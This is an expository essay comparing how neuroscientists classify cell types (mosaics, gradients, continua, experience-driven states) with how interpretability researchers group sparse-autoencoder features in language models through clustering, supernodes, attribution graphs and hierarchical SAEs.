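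Other findings seem to contradict the cortical mosaics. *Three-dimensional single-cell transcriptome imaging of thick tissues* (Fang, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies of the mouse visual cortex and the human temporal lobe found that inhibitory neurons of the same subclass, such as two Pvalb cells, tend to sit side by side in pairs. Both patterns can occur if the paired cells usually come from different clusters of one subclass. Checking this requires measuring distances in three dimensions. Fang and colleagues made that easier by extending RNA imaging from slices about 10 micrometres thick to slices of 100 and 200 micrometres. They also detected twice as much RNA per cell in the 100-micrometre slices, presumably because these contain most cells whole, and the extra RNA should reduce labelling errors.

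Li and colleagues found no mosaics in the mouse superior colliculus, which receives signals from the retina. Cells with the same kind of visual response were not spaced apart, and a cell's nearest neighbour was often of its own type. Some types occupied separate areas. Regular spacing can therefore be evidence for a type where the circuit needs even coverage, but a lack of regular spacing is not evidence against a type.

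### A sharp border with gradients on either side

Studies that find evidence for continua often find evidence for gaps too. O'Leary, Sullivan and colleagues hand-picked 1,231 excitatory neurons from a part of the mouse brain involved in fear and reward (*Extensive and spatially variable within-cell-type heterogeneity across the basolateral amygdala*, 2020). They sequenced the cells deeply, detecting about 5,900 genes in each. The cells fell into two groups, which differed significantly in 415 genes. A classifier trained on 100 cells put 92 per cent of the others in the right group.

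The researchers then located the groups in slices of brain. Marker genes for one group were active mainly in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, and markers for the other in the adjoining basal nucleus. To examine single cells at the border, they imaged 12 genes together and gave each cell an index based on one marker from each group:

$$\frac{E_{Cplx1} - E_{Negr1}}{E_{Cplx1} + E_{Negr1}}$$

$E$ is the level of the named gene, so the index runs from −1 for a cell that uses only *Negr1* to 1 for a cell that uses only *Cplx1*. Most cells lay near one end or the other, with few in between, and the index changed sharply at the border between the nuclei. The formula exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a cell scores −1 or 1 whenever the microscope misses one gene's RNA. But missed RNA would not make the index change at that border.

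An earlier study that sequenced each cell less deeply had not separated these two excitatory groups. Poor measurement can therefore hide a gap in real data, as it does in the worked example. Someone who believes in discrete types could reasonably expect even better data to divide the two groups further.

With a finer setting, O'Leary and colleagues' algorithm split the lateral group into two subpopulations and the basal group into four. The subpopulations were adjacent or intermingled, and the classifier made most of its mistakes where they met. Marker genes for a subpopulation were expressed more strongly towards one side of its nucleus and faded gradually towards the other. Genes that marked the same subpopulation also faded at different places, whereas at a real border they should change together.

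The two lateral subpopulations still differed significantly in 199 genes, but so would the two ends of a long gradient.

Similar gradients occur elsewhere in the cortex. Yuste and colleagues mention that the dendrites of layer 2/3 pyramidal cells change smoothly in length and complexity from the front of the mouse cortex to the back, and that gene expression varies gradually across the human cortex. They suggest that the human gradient may reflect gradients of transcription factors in the embryo.

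### A triangle of cells in layer 2/3

In layer 2/3 of the mouse visual cortex, researchers have tried to show that the continuum is not an effect of noise. Clustering divides the layer's excitatory neurons into three types, A, B and C, found mostly in its upper, middle and lower parts. In *Spatial profiling of the interplay between cell type- and vision-dependent transcriptomic programs*, Xie, Jain and colleagues (2024) studied these neurons in four-week-old mice. They combined sequencing of cell nuclei with images of the RNA of 500 genes in brain slices, including 170 chosen because they help distinguish the three types.

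Gene expression changed gradually with depth, but this alone is weak evidence for a continuum. If the sublayers of three discrete types overlap, the mixture shifts gradually from mostly A to mostly B, and the average level of each gene shifts with it, even though no cell is intermediate. Evidence therefore has to come from individual cells. When Xie and colleagues plotted the cells on the first two principal components, the cells formed a V inside a triangle, with A, B and C at the corners and many cells between them.

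To check that noise had not blurred three separate groups together, they randomly shuffled each gene's expression levels among cells of the same type. In a continuum, a cell near the border with another type has intermediate levels of many genes at once. Shuffling breaks up these combinations, because the cell may now get one gene's level from a cell near the border and another's from a cell far away. If the types are discrete and the variation inside each is independent noise, there are no such combinations, so shuffling changes nothing.

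Suppose cells lie evenly on a line from 0 to 1, 100 genes each follow a cell's position exactly, and an algorithm cuts the line at 0.5. Before shuffling, the average of a cell's 100 genes can be anything from 0 to 1. Shuffling each gene separately within each half gives every cell 100 levels drawn from different cells, so the averages stay close to 0.25 in the lower half and 0.75 in the upper half. This creates a wide gap that was not in the original data.

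Shuffling split the real cells into three clear clusters, so Xie and colleagues concluded that the continuum is genuine. In simulations, the test could tell a continuum from discrete types only when the noise was low or moderate. Shuffling does not split a very noisy continuum, so the test can miss one. The main risk of mistaking discrete types for a continuum comes from variation that affects many genes together within a type, such as differences in the quality of the nuclei. Shuffling would remove this variation too and make the types look sharper, as it does with a real continuum.

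The researchers chose genes that distinguish A, B and C, so it is not surprising that the three types ended up at the corners. But they found much the same triangle on the third and fourth principal components when they started from 6,360 genes that vary strongly between cells. The triangle also hardly changed when they left out some of the cells or genes.

### Why a continuum might be useful

Xie and colleagues explained the triangle with multi-tasking theory, which treats a cell's gene expression as a compromise between tasks. Each corner, or archetype, is the best gene expression for one task, and a cell performs that task worse the further it is from the corner. A cell outside the triangle could get closer to all three corners, and so do better at every task, by moving to the nearest point on the edge. A cell inside can get closer to one corner only by moving away from another. Natural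 selection should therefore favour cells inside the triangle.

This does not yet explain why the cells spread out instead of collecting at the corners. The theory's answer is that cells in different places need different compromises. Take two tasks, and let $x$ be a cell's gene expression on a scale from 0, ideal for the first task, to 1, ideal for the second. Let $s$ be the cell's depth, from 0 at the top of the layer to 1 at the bottom, and let the second task become steadily more important with depth. If performance falls with the square of the distance from the ideal, the value of a cell at depth $s$ is

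$$(1-s)(1-x^2) + s\,\big(1-(1-x)^2\big)$$

This is highest when $x = s$, so the best cell a quarter of the way down has $x = 0.25$ and the best cell halfway down has $x = 0.5$. The best arrangement is therefore a smooth gradient of gene expression that follows depth.

If performance instead drops quickly with the first small departure from the ideal and then levels off, as when the loss grows with the square root of the distance, a compromise is bad at both tasks. The best cells then have $x = 0$ throughout the upper half of the layer and $x = 1$ throughout the lower half, which makes two discrete types. So a trade-off alone is not enough to predict a continuum, and biologists would also have to measure how performance falls off.

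The theory predicts that if gene expression varies along a line, cells should be arranged along at least one direction in the tissue, and if it fills a flat surface, along at least two. The V in layer 2/3 runs from A through B to C, which is also their order by depth. This fits the theory, but any process that sets gene expression according to depth would produce the same match.

It is also unclear what the three tasks are. Genes that guide axons and help cells stick together are prominent at all three corners, and the three types send axons to the higher visual areas in different patterns. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that any account of what the continuum does is only speculation. The triangle describes the cells' gene expression well, but the explanation for it, though plausible, will remain untested until someone measures how well the cells perform a specific task.

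### Types and temporary states

Cells that fall between two types might also be cells of one type in different states. States brought on by experience can last a long time, according to *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. Chemical marks on DNA and the proteins that package it keep some genes permanently off, and researchers once hoped to use these marks to tell states from types. Over the past 20 years, however, they have found that experience changes many of the marks, even in mature neurons.

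Xie and colleagues compared mice raised normally with mice kept in the dark for a week from the age of three weeks. An earlier analysis of the same kind of data had concluded that darkness disrupted the layer 2/3 cell types, because the clusters in dark-reared mice did not match A, B and C. Xie and colleagues found two sets of genes. One separated dark-reared from normal cells and included many genes that respond quickly to a neuron's activity. The other separated A, B and C and included many genes for wiring and synapses.

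In normal mice, cells varied 2.9 times as much along the components that separate the types as along those linked to rearing. In dark-reared mice, they varied 2.8 times as much along the rearing components as along the type components. A clustering algorithm tends to divide cells where they vary most, so it split the dark-reared cells mainly by state. When the researchers used only the 286 genes linked to identity, they recovered three clusters that matched A, B and C. Whether the types seemed to survive dark rearing therefore depended on which genes were used.

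Principal components are always at right angles, so the separation into two sets is partly a product of the method. The overlap with genes that other experiments had linked to activity is better evidence. Genes that respond early to activity were heavily over-represented on the components that separate the rearing conditions and absent from those that separate the types. Genes that respond later were split equally between the two.

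After a week without light, the corners of the triangle stayed almost where they were, but cells were less common near B and C and more common near A. The same shift was present ten days later in mice that had remained in the dark, so it was not a brief reaction. Sequencing destroys a cell, so it cannot track one neuron from B towards A. If individual cells did move, darkness changed what the classification treats as their lasting identity.

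One way round the problem is to allow each cell more than one label. A method by Dylan Kotliar and colleagues, described in The Transmitter, represents a cell's expression as a sum of several gene programmes, so a cell can have an identity programme and an activity programme at once. Applied to the visual cortex of mice that had been in darkness or light, the method found some activity programmes shared by several cell types and others confined to one. But the essay does not settle whether a gradual change across a brain region amounts to several subtypes or to one type adjusting to its surroundings. In the amygdala, O'Leary and colleagues argued against activity as the main cause of such a change, because most of the graded genes have no known link to activity. The two that do, *Bdnf* and *Nr4a2*, followed different patterns.

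### Discrete functions from graded genes

Cells can differ smoothly in gene expression and still do distinct things. If a process responds steeply to the level of a protein, a small difference near the threshold has a large effect. For example, if the response is $x^8/(1+x^8)$, where $x$ is the protein's level divided by the threshold level, a cell with 80 per cent of the threshold level responds at 14 per cent of the maximum, and a cell with 125 per cent responds at 86 per cent. Cells spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between half the threshold and double it would form a continuum in gene expression, but about two-thirds of them would respond at less than 14 per cent or more than 86 per cent of the maximum.

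A growing axon that meets a fork must take one branch or send a side branch down each, and a small difference in a guidance molecule might decide which. A gradient across neurons could therefore produce discrete differences in where their axons go. That possibility weakens the argument that a continuum in adult gene expression rules out discrete types. But it needs evidence in each case, and the firing of neurons in the motor cortex varied smoothly within subclasses.

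Functional studies of the cortex have not produced clear categories either. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports an analysis, unpublished at the time, in which most cells in the mouse cortex were unspecialised. The researchers warned colleagues to be careful about naming neurons after what they respond to.

### Labels with probabilities

Yuste and colleagues proposed a probabilistic definition of cell types, which lies between the two sides because it does not require every border to be sharp. They also wanted the classification to be hierarchical and to include information about development. They noted that its finer branches still had little confirmation from other kinds of measurement. For instance, excitatory neurons on different main branches send axons to different places, but the targets of the finer types overlap.

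The amygdala fits such a hierarchy, with a gap between the two main groups and gradients inside each. A probability is hard to interpret, though, because it can mean two things. In the earlier example of two types with averages 3 apart, a cell whose measured level is 1 unit past the halfway point has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to the nearer type if the measurement is perfect, but only 72 per cent if it has an error of 1.5. The cell belongs to one type in both cases, and the probability is lower in the second because the researcher knows less about the cell.

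In a continuum, 72 per cent would instead describe where the cell lies between two reference points. Measuring more genes or reducing noise helps to tell the cases apart, because the probabilities move towards 0 or 100 per cent for cells from discrete types but settle at intermediate values for cells in a continuum. A classifier trained to name types can obscure this difference, because with enough genes it will assign even a cell in a continuum to one side of an arbitrary border with high probability. For cells like those in layer 2/3, it is therefore more useful to record a subclass and a position along the gradient than a fine type and its probability.

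## How features in neural networks are grouped

Researchers group the features of an artificial network in much the same way that neuroscientists group cells. They measure something about each feature, decide how to compare two features, and have an algorithm or a person put similar ones together. Unlike neuroscientists, they can read every weight exactly and run the network as often as they like. But all their measurements depend on one set of trained weights, so agreement between two measurements is weaker evidence than it would be for a cell.

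### What researchers can measure on a feature

| Measurement on a feature | How researchers obtain it | Nearest counterpart in a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | Read it from the SAE's weights | Gene expression |
| Inputs that activate it | Run text or images through the network and note where the feature is active | Responses to stimuli |
| Weights to and from other features | Calculate them from the weights of the SAE and the network | Wiring |
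| Effect on the output | Turn the feature up or down and rerun the network | Stimulating or silencing the cell |

Decoder directions match transcriptomes only loosely. Both are long lists of numbers, with the same set of entries for every feature or every cell, so the same algorithms can cluster them. But RNA counts describe the inside of a cell, while a decoder direction is the signal a feature sends to later layers, which is closer to what an axon carries. Features have no obvious counterpart to a cell's shape.

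The table also hides how closely the four measurements depend on one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, calculate the weights between features with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It learns to predict what a layer's units will compute from their input, instead of copying their activations. For a feature $s$ that writes to one layer and a feature $t$ that reads from a later one, the weight is

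$$w_{s\to t} = \mathbf{d}_s^{\top} J\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_s$ is the decoder direction of $s$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$, the weights $t$ applies to its input. The matrix $J$ describes how the layers in between carry a signal from $s$ to $t$ on a given prompt.

If two features have decoder directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, the directions are only 0.45 apart, so the features' weights to any target can differ by at most 0.45 times the length of $J\mathbf{e}_t$. At a cosine of 0.99 the limit is 0.14. When a researcher groups features by decoder direction, any similarity in outgoing weights within a group therefore follows mostly from the grouping itself. The same holds for a feature's direct effect on the output, which is also a product of its decoder direction with fixed vectors.

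The inputs that activate a feature depend on its encoder, which has separate weights from its decoder, but training aligns the two. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160m, reports a median cosine of 0.94 between the encoder and decoder directions of the features it examined in layer 6. If the SAE wrongly fuses two properties into one feature, the error will show up in all four measurements. This is similar to the damaged cell that fires abnormally and also loses RNA, except that cell damage is occasional, while every feature comes from the same SAE.

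Intervening in the original network comes closest to a separate measurement, because training the SAE does not change the original weights and the later layers may not respond as the SAE's weights predict. Researchers can also train a second SAE or a second network from a different random start and check whether the same groups appear.

### Clustering decoder directions

The simplest method uses only the features' decoder directions. It computes the cosine between every pair and uses one minus the cosine as a distance. Researchers often then run UMAP, which links each feature to its nearest neighbours and arranges the features in a few dimensions so that linked ones stay close together. Bricken and colleagues drew such maps in 2023 and noticed neighbourhoods of related features.

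A second program, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions among the points. It defines the distance between points $a$ and $b$ as

$$d'(a,b) = \max\{\mathrm{core}(a),\ \mathrm{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

where $\mathrm{core}(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Two features 0.2 apart whose core distances are 0.3 and 0.6 therefore count as 0.6 apart, which pushes isolated points away from everything else. HDBSCAN joins points in order of this distance and keeps the groups that last over the widest range of densities. The researcher sets $k$ and the smallest allowed group. Points that belong to no lasting group go into a noise category, so HDBSCAN, unlike the Louvain algorithm, can leave a feature unclassified.

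The groups are often easy to interpret, for example as the days of the week or the points of the compass. But with strict settings, HDBSCAN can put most of an SAE's features in the noise category, so that the interpretable groups cover only a small minority of the features. UMAP can also distort HDBSCAN's results, because it rescales distances so that every point has some close neighbours. This removes some of the density differences HDBSCAN relies on and can open gaps in a continuous cloud.

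Similar directions don't always reflect similar meanings. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched the language model Gemma 2 2B for pairs of concepts separated by the same step, such as Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern. Their first search, among SAE features, found mostly noise. In the model's own first-layer activations, they found that word pairs differed mainly in word length. The step from Austria to Vienna didn't match the step from Switzerland to Bern because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. Tasic and colleagues had the same kind of problem with cells, and dropped components that varied with experimental batch.

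Li and colleagues removed the distraction with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups known in advance, and the clusters became much tighter. But the method started with the groups it was meant to reveal, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it can tighten even randomly labeled groups. Checking the result on word pairs left out of the analysis would guard against this form of double dipping.

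Comparing the similarity of decoder directions with chance is a weak test. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of an activation in Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 is 14 standard deviations from zero. A better test is whether groups of similar directions agree with a measure other than direction.

### Features that are active together

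Li and colleagues did such a test with an SAE of about 16,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and divided each into blocks of 256 tokens, using up to four blocks per document. They counted a feature as active in a block if its strength exceeded 1 on any token. For each pair of features, they then counted the blocks in which both were active.

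They tried five ways of turning the counts into a measure of similarity, or affinity. Suppose feature A is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and feature B in 20. The second column of the table assumes B is active only when A is, and the third assumes the two features are unrelated and are both active in two blocks by chance.

| Affinity | B active only with A | A and B unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Simple matching (share of blocks in which they agree) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
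| Jaccard (blocks with both, divided by blocks with either) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Dice (twice the blocks with both, divided by the two totals added) | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Overlap (blocks with both, divided by the rarer feature's total) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Phi (correlation between the two features) | 0.43 | 0.00 |

Simple matching gives pairs of rare features similarly high scores, because both features are inactive in most blocks. The overlap coefficient gives a perfect score to any pair in which one feature is active only in blocks where the other is also active. Phi is zero for unrelated features, however common they are. Switching from one measure to another can therefore change the groups even when the data stay the same.

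Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which treats the affinities as weighted links in a graph. In its usual form, it computes the matrix

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ is the table of affinities, and $D$ holds each feature's total affinity on its diagonal. If the graph falls into $k$ separate pieces, the $k$ smallest eigenvalues of $L$ are all zero, and their eigenvectors show which piece each feature is in. The program uses each feature's entries in these eigenvectors as coordinates and splits the points around $k$ centres. The researcher chooses $k$.

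When Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups, one was active mainly on computer code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three groups, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long documents such as scientific papers. The group for code and mathematics appeared with all five affinity measures. Li and colleagues called the groups lobes, after the functional regions of the brain. Brain regions are a better comparison than cell types here, because a region is a patch of neighbouring cells of many types, whereas cells of the same type in the retina are spaced apart.

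The researchers formed the lobes without using the features' directions, so they could compare the lobes with clusters based on the cosines of decoder directions. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which has the same scale as the adjusted Rand index. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on held-out features. Phi gave the best agreement on both tests. For null models, they shuffled the cluster labels in the first test and replaced the decoder directions with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above the null results, respectively.

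Those numbers rule out chance, but they are a poor measure of how strong the agreement is. With 16,000 items, the correlation between two unrelated lists has a standard deviation of about 0.008, so even a weak correlation of 0.08 is ten standard deviations from zero. Features that varied smoothly from mathematical to literary would also pass both tests, as long as their directions varied along the same gradient.

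Both null models are also lenient. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which studies how such models represent genes, ranks shuffling the entries of the vectors as the least strict of its controls. Its stricter controls preserve the number of neighbours each gene has, or shuffle labels only among pairs of genes with similar coexpression. A stricter test of the lobes could shuffle labels only among features that are active equally often.

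The SAE itself may also produce part of the agreement. Activations on computer code probably share a common component. If two features that are active on code each add their own component to the common one, and all three components are equal in length and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the features is 0.5. The sparsity penalty favors such features, because including the common component in each of them removes the need for a separate code feature. The penalty would then cause features that are active together to point in similar directions. Li and colleagues left open why the structure forms. Training an SAE on a network with random weights and repeating the comparison would show how much of the agreement comes from the method.

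### Supernodes merged by hand

The groups described so far cover a whole SAE, but researchers who want to explain one answer need groups only for the few hundred features behind it. They start with an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes include the features active on a prompt and whose links show how strongly each feature drives another. A link's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight $w_{s\to t}$. Ameisen and colleagues prune these graphs by a factor of about ten, which loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links can remain. A person then merges related features into supernodes.

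Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to answer a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They merged features into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", based on the texts that activate each feature and its place in the attribution graph. The links ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" towards "say Austin", which suggests that the model works out the state before the city.

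They fixed the supernodes before testing them, so the tests could not influence the grouping. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to Sacramento.

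The method guarantees part of the agreement between graph and experiment. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. They acknowledge this and rely mostly on changes in the model's answers. They also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a biased selection.

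Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, later tested hand-made supernodes against a null model. They used a public graph for the same Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B, in which a person had sorted 22 features into five named supernodes. For each of the other 49 states, they suppressed that state's features and amplified the Dallas, Texas or Austin ones. The answer became Austin for 38 states. When they shuffled the supernode names among the same 22 features, it became Austin for none, so the names matter as well as the choice of features.

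A supernode groups features for one prompt, and the same feature can belong to a "Texas" supernode in one graph and a broader supernode in another. Birardi and Paulo point out that some members have several meanings across the whole dictionary and are included only for the meaning relevant to the prompt. A cell type is supposed to hold across experiments, so a supernode is closer to a set of cells that take part in the same task.

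### Supernodes made automatically

Merging features by hand can take one to two hours per graph, and in 2026 several groups automated this step. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini. The model describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, adds the rest in batches of 50, then merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones.

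They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a supernode's description and ten feature descriptions, then picked the feature that belonged to the supernode. It was right 81 per cent of the time for automatic supernodes of about the same size as the human ones, 67 per cent for the human ones and 22 per cent for random groups. This test favours the automatic method because that method formed its groups by reading the same kind of descriptions. In another test, the model had to recognise texts that activate the group's features. The automatic and human supernodes tied at 82 per cent, against 55 per cent for random groups.

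These scores measure whether a language model can recognise a theme in a group, not whether the group has a role in the network. Birardi and Paulo cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that similar scores for single features can be as high in networks with random weights as in trained ones. Patel and colleagues therefore also ran 100 prompts like the Dallas one. Their method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97, and suppressing it made the correct answer less likely. On arithmetic, the method's labels were too coarse to capture known structure, possibly because it ignores which layers features are in and the weights between features.

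*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by role from the start. It works directly with the units of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which removes the SAE as a source of shared error. For each unit and prompt, it calculates how much each earlier token contributes to the unit's activation, and how much the unit contributes to the score of each likely next token. It then compares each pair of units using one cosine for inputs and one for outputs, sets negative cosines to zero, and combines the two with a harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, so units count as similar only if both their inputs and their outputs match. Finally, spectral clustering sorts the units into a number of groups set by hand.

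They chose this version because its groups were fairly even in size and rarely mixed units that push the output in opposite directions. The groups are poorly separated, though. On the capital-city prompts, the average silhouette score was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. A score of 0.19 means roughly that a unit is 19 per cent closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. The boundaries between neighbouring groups must therefore be gradual, much like those between t-types within a subclass.

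Some of the groups still had specific effects. Silencing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of Austin from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of Oklahoma to 22.1 per cent, while silencing most other groups changed little. Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give dangerous advice about pills, dividing the units into 20 groups. Silencing a group of 13 units that respond to the word "pills" raised the share of harmful replies from 28 to 88 per cent, though about a fifth of the replies were then incoherent. A group can evidently be useful for changing a model's behaviour even if it has no clear border.

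Birardi and Paulo also automated the grouping, and tested it against the strictest controls of the three. They ran each feature on four or five extra prompts that vary the concepts in the original, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". They summarised its behaviour in seven numbers, including how consistently it peaks on the same token, and used fixed thresholds to assign it one of four roles. For example, a feature that always peaks on one word is a detector for that word, and a later-layer feature that peaks just before a word is a "say" feature. They grouped features with the same role and name into a supernode.

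They tested the supernodes by trying to change the answer to a question, as in the Dallas example. One control used random features from outside the supernodes, with the same number in each layer. Another used the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels, up to the same total influence. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer.

| Question | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
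|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures in the first column overstate how well the supernodes work, because they take the best of seven combinations of supernodes and several strengths for each attempt. With a fixed combination and strength, the supernodes succeed in 31.4 per cent of attempts for state capitals, 23.5 per cent for company founders, 6.7 per cent for authors and 4.4 per cent for painters. At the fixed strength, the random features succeed in 4.6 per cent of attempts for state capitals, 0.5 per cent for company founders and none for authors or painters. A search for the best strength gave the random features 0.7 per cent for state capitals, lower than at the fixed strength, which makes sense only if the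 two runs were scored differently.

These controls show that the labelled features matter to the answer, but they give weaker evidence about where one supernode should end and the next begin. In one failure, amplifying the Kansas supernode made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The supernode seems to have covered Kansas cities in general.

The researchers also tested whether their four roles match natural clusters among about 8,000 features, each described by six numbers. The best number of groups was 8, 10 or 13, depending on which of three clustering methods they used. The four roles agreed with the ten-group division at an adjusted Rand index of about 0.62, and changing any threshold by 10 per cent reassigned at most 1.5 per cent of the features. The roles are stable, but the data would allow a much finer division and do not settle how many roles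 there should be. The researchers had no standard clustering method to compare against. An earlier post about their method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports that it beat geometric clustering on measures of readability, but the 2026 version of the paper omits that comparison.

### Hierarchies built in during training

All these methods group features after the SAE has been trained. The Matryoshka SAE, a 2025 design named after nested Russian dolls, builds levels into the training. The researcher orders the features and marks several cut-offs, such as the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. The features before each cut-off must copy the activation on their own, so the loss adds up the errors of all the copies:

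$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in M}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

Here $M$ is the set of cut-offs and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the copy made from the first $m$ features. The early features contribute to every copy, including those made without the later features, which pushes them towards general properties. The later features add detail.

The design is meant to prevent feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on inputs where both apply. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part for "animal" and a part for "dog", each of length 1 and at right angles. An ordinary SAE can represent it with two features of strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$, or with a single dog feature that points between the two parts, with strength 1.41 and a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Both options copy the activation perfectly, so training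 favours the second, and the animal feature stays inactive on dogs. In a Matryoshka SAE with only the animal feature before the first cut-off, leaving that feature inactive raises the squared error of the first copy from 1 to 2. Keeping it active is then the better solution as long as $\lambda$ is below about 1.7.

The cut-offs sort features into levels but don't determine which features belong under which. A researcher still has to decide that "dog" belongs under "animal", usually because the two are active together or point in similar directions, and those measurements have the same problems here as before. The design also imposes levels on any data, just as Tasic and colleagues' procedure produces a tree even from clusters with no hierarchy. A fair null test would train the same SAE on activations built from features with no hierarchy, then compare it with the SAE trained on real activations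 to see how neatly the later features seem to nest under the earlier ones in each.

*HiPACE* ran a related test on families of features. Its null model replaced the real siblings, the specific features under one general feature, with random sets to see whether the correlations found for the real families would reappear. They did not reappear in any of 500 random draws for either of the two main statistics, which gives a *P* value of 0.002, the lowest that 500 draws allow. A third statistic failed the test, with a *P* value of 0.108, so the null model can reject a result. The random sets were not matched to the real families on several properties at once, including how common the tokens are and how similar the words look, so a family could pass just because its words look alike.

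In a second experiment, *HiPACE* combined the activations of one to four specific features. The general feature's direction became steadily more active as more features were combined, with a rank correlation of 0.96 in two of the three layers. A hierarchy would produce this result, but so would the geometry of the directions alone. If each specific feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the general direction, adding one at strength 1 gives 0.3 along that direction, and adding four gives 1.2.

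## Whether features form discrete groups or a continuum

Neurons are physically separate cells before anyone measures them, but the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend on its size, sparsity penalty and random seed.

This weakens the usual test for discrete cell types, which looks for sparsely populated regions between groups. If the points are features, training a larger SAE may fill a sparse region. Activations are safer points to use, because the network produces one for each input whether or not anyone has trained an SAE. In this respect an activation corresponds to a cell, and a feature is more like the centre of a cluster.

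### Features that split

When Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes, they found that one feature in a small SAE often corresponded to several narrower features in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues recall Bricken's example of base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. A small SAE had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

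Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting on a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the first letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then looked for SAE features that did the same job. One SAE had two features for the letter L, one for lower case and one for upper case. To count splits, they gave a classifier one more SAE feature at a time and recorded a split whenever the classifier's F1 score rose by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines how often its yes answers are right with the share of true cases it catches. They picked the threshold after looking at cases like L, so the number of splits depends partly on their choice. SAEs that allowed fewer active features per input split more often.

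They consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless, because a researcher can find both halves and decide whether to treat them as one. Absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on inputs where both apply, is harder to notice. One SAE had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words, but on "short" a feature for that word was active instead. The decoder direction of the "short" feature had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But the "short" feature was about five times as strongly active, so it added roughly as much "starts with S" to the activation as the general feature did on other words.

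Chanin and colleagues tested whether this amount mattered by switching off the "short" feature, and the model's preference for the right letter fell sharply. Switching it off made little difference when they first removed the part of the feature that pointed along the probe's direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases in which the general feature is weakly active or several specific features jointly represent the general concept.

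Absorption also distorts the measures that researchers use to group features. If the general feature were active on every word starting with S, its overlap coefficient with the "short" feature would be 1. With absorption, the two features are never active together, so a researcher who counts single words gets a coefficient of 0, the same as for two features that exclude each other.

### No canonical list

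Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features breaks down into smaller ones). SAEs did badly on their tests of completeness and atomicity.

One study tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by adding a feature from a larger SAE and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller SAE was missing information, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and now counts it twice. Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the study sorted them by the cosine similarity between decoder directions. On GPT-2 Small, features whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the error.

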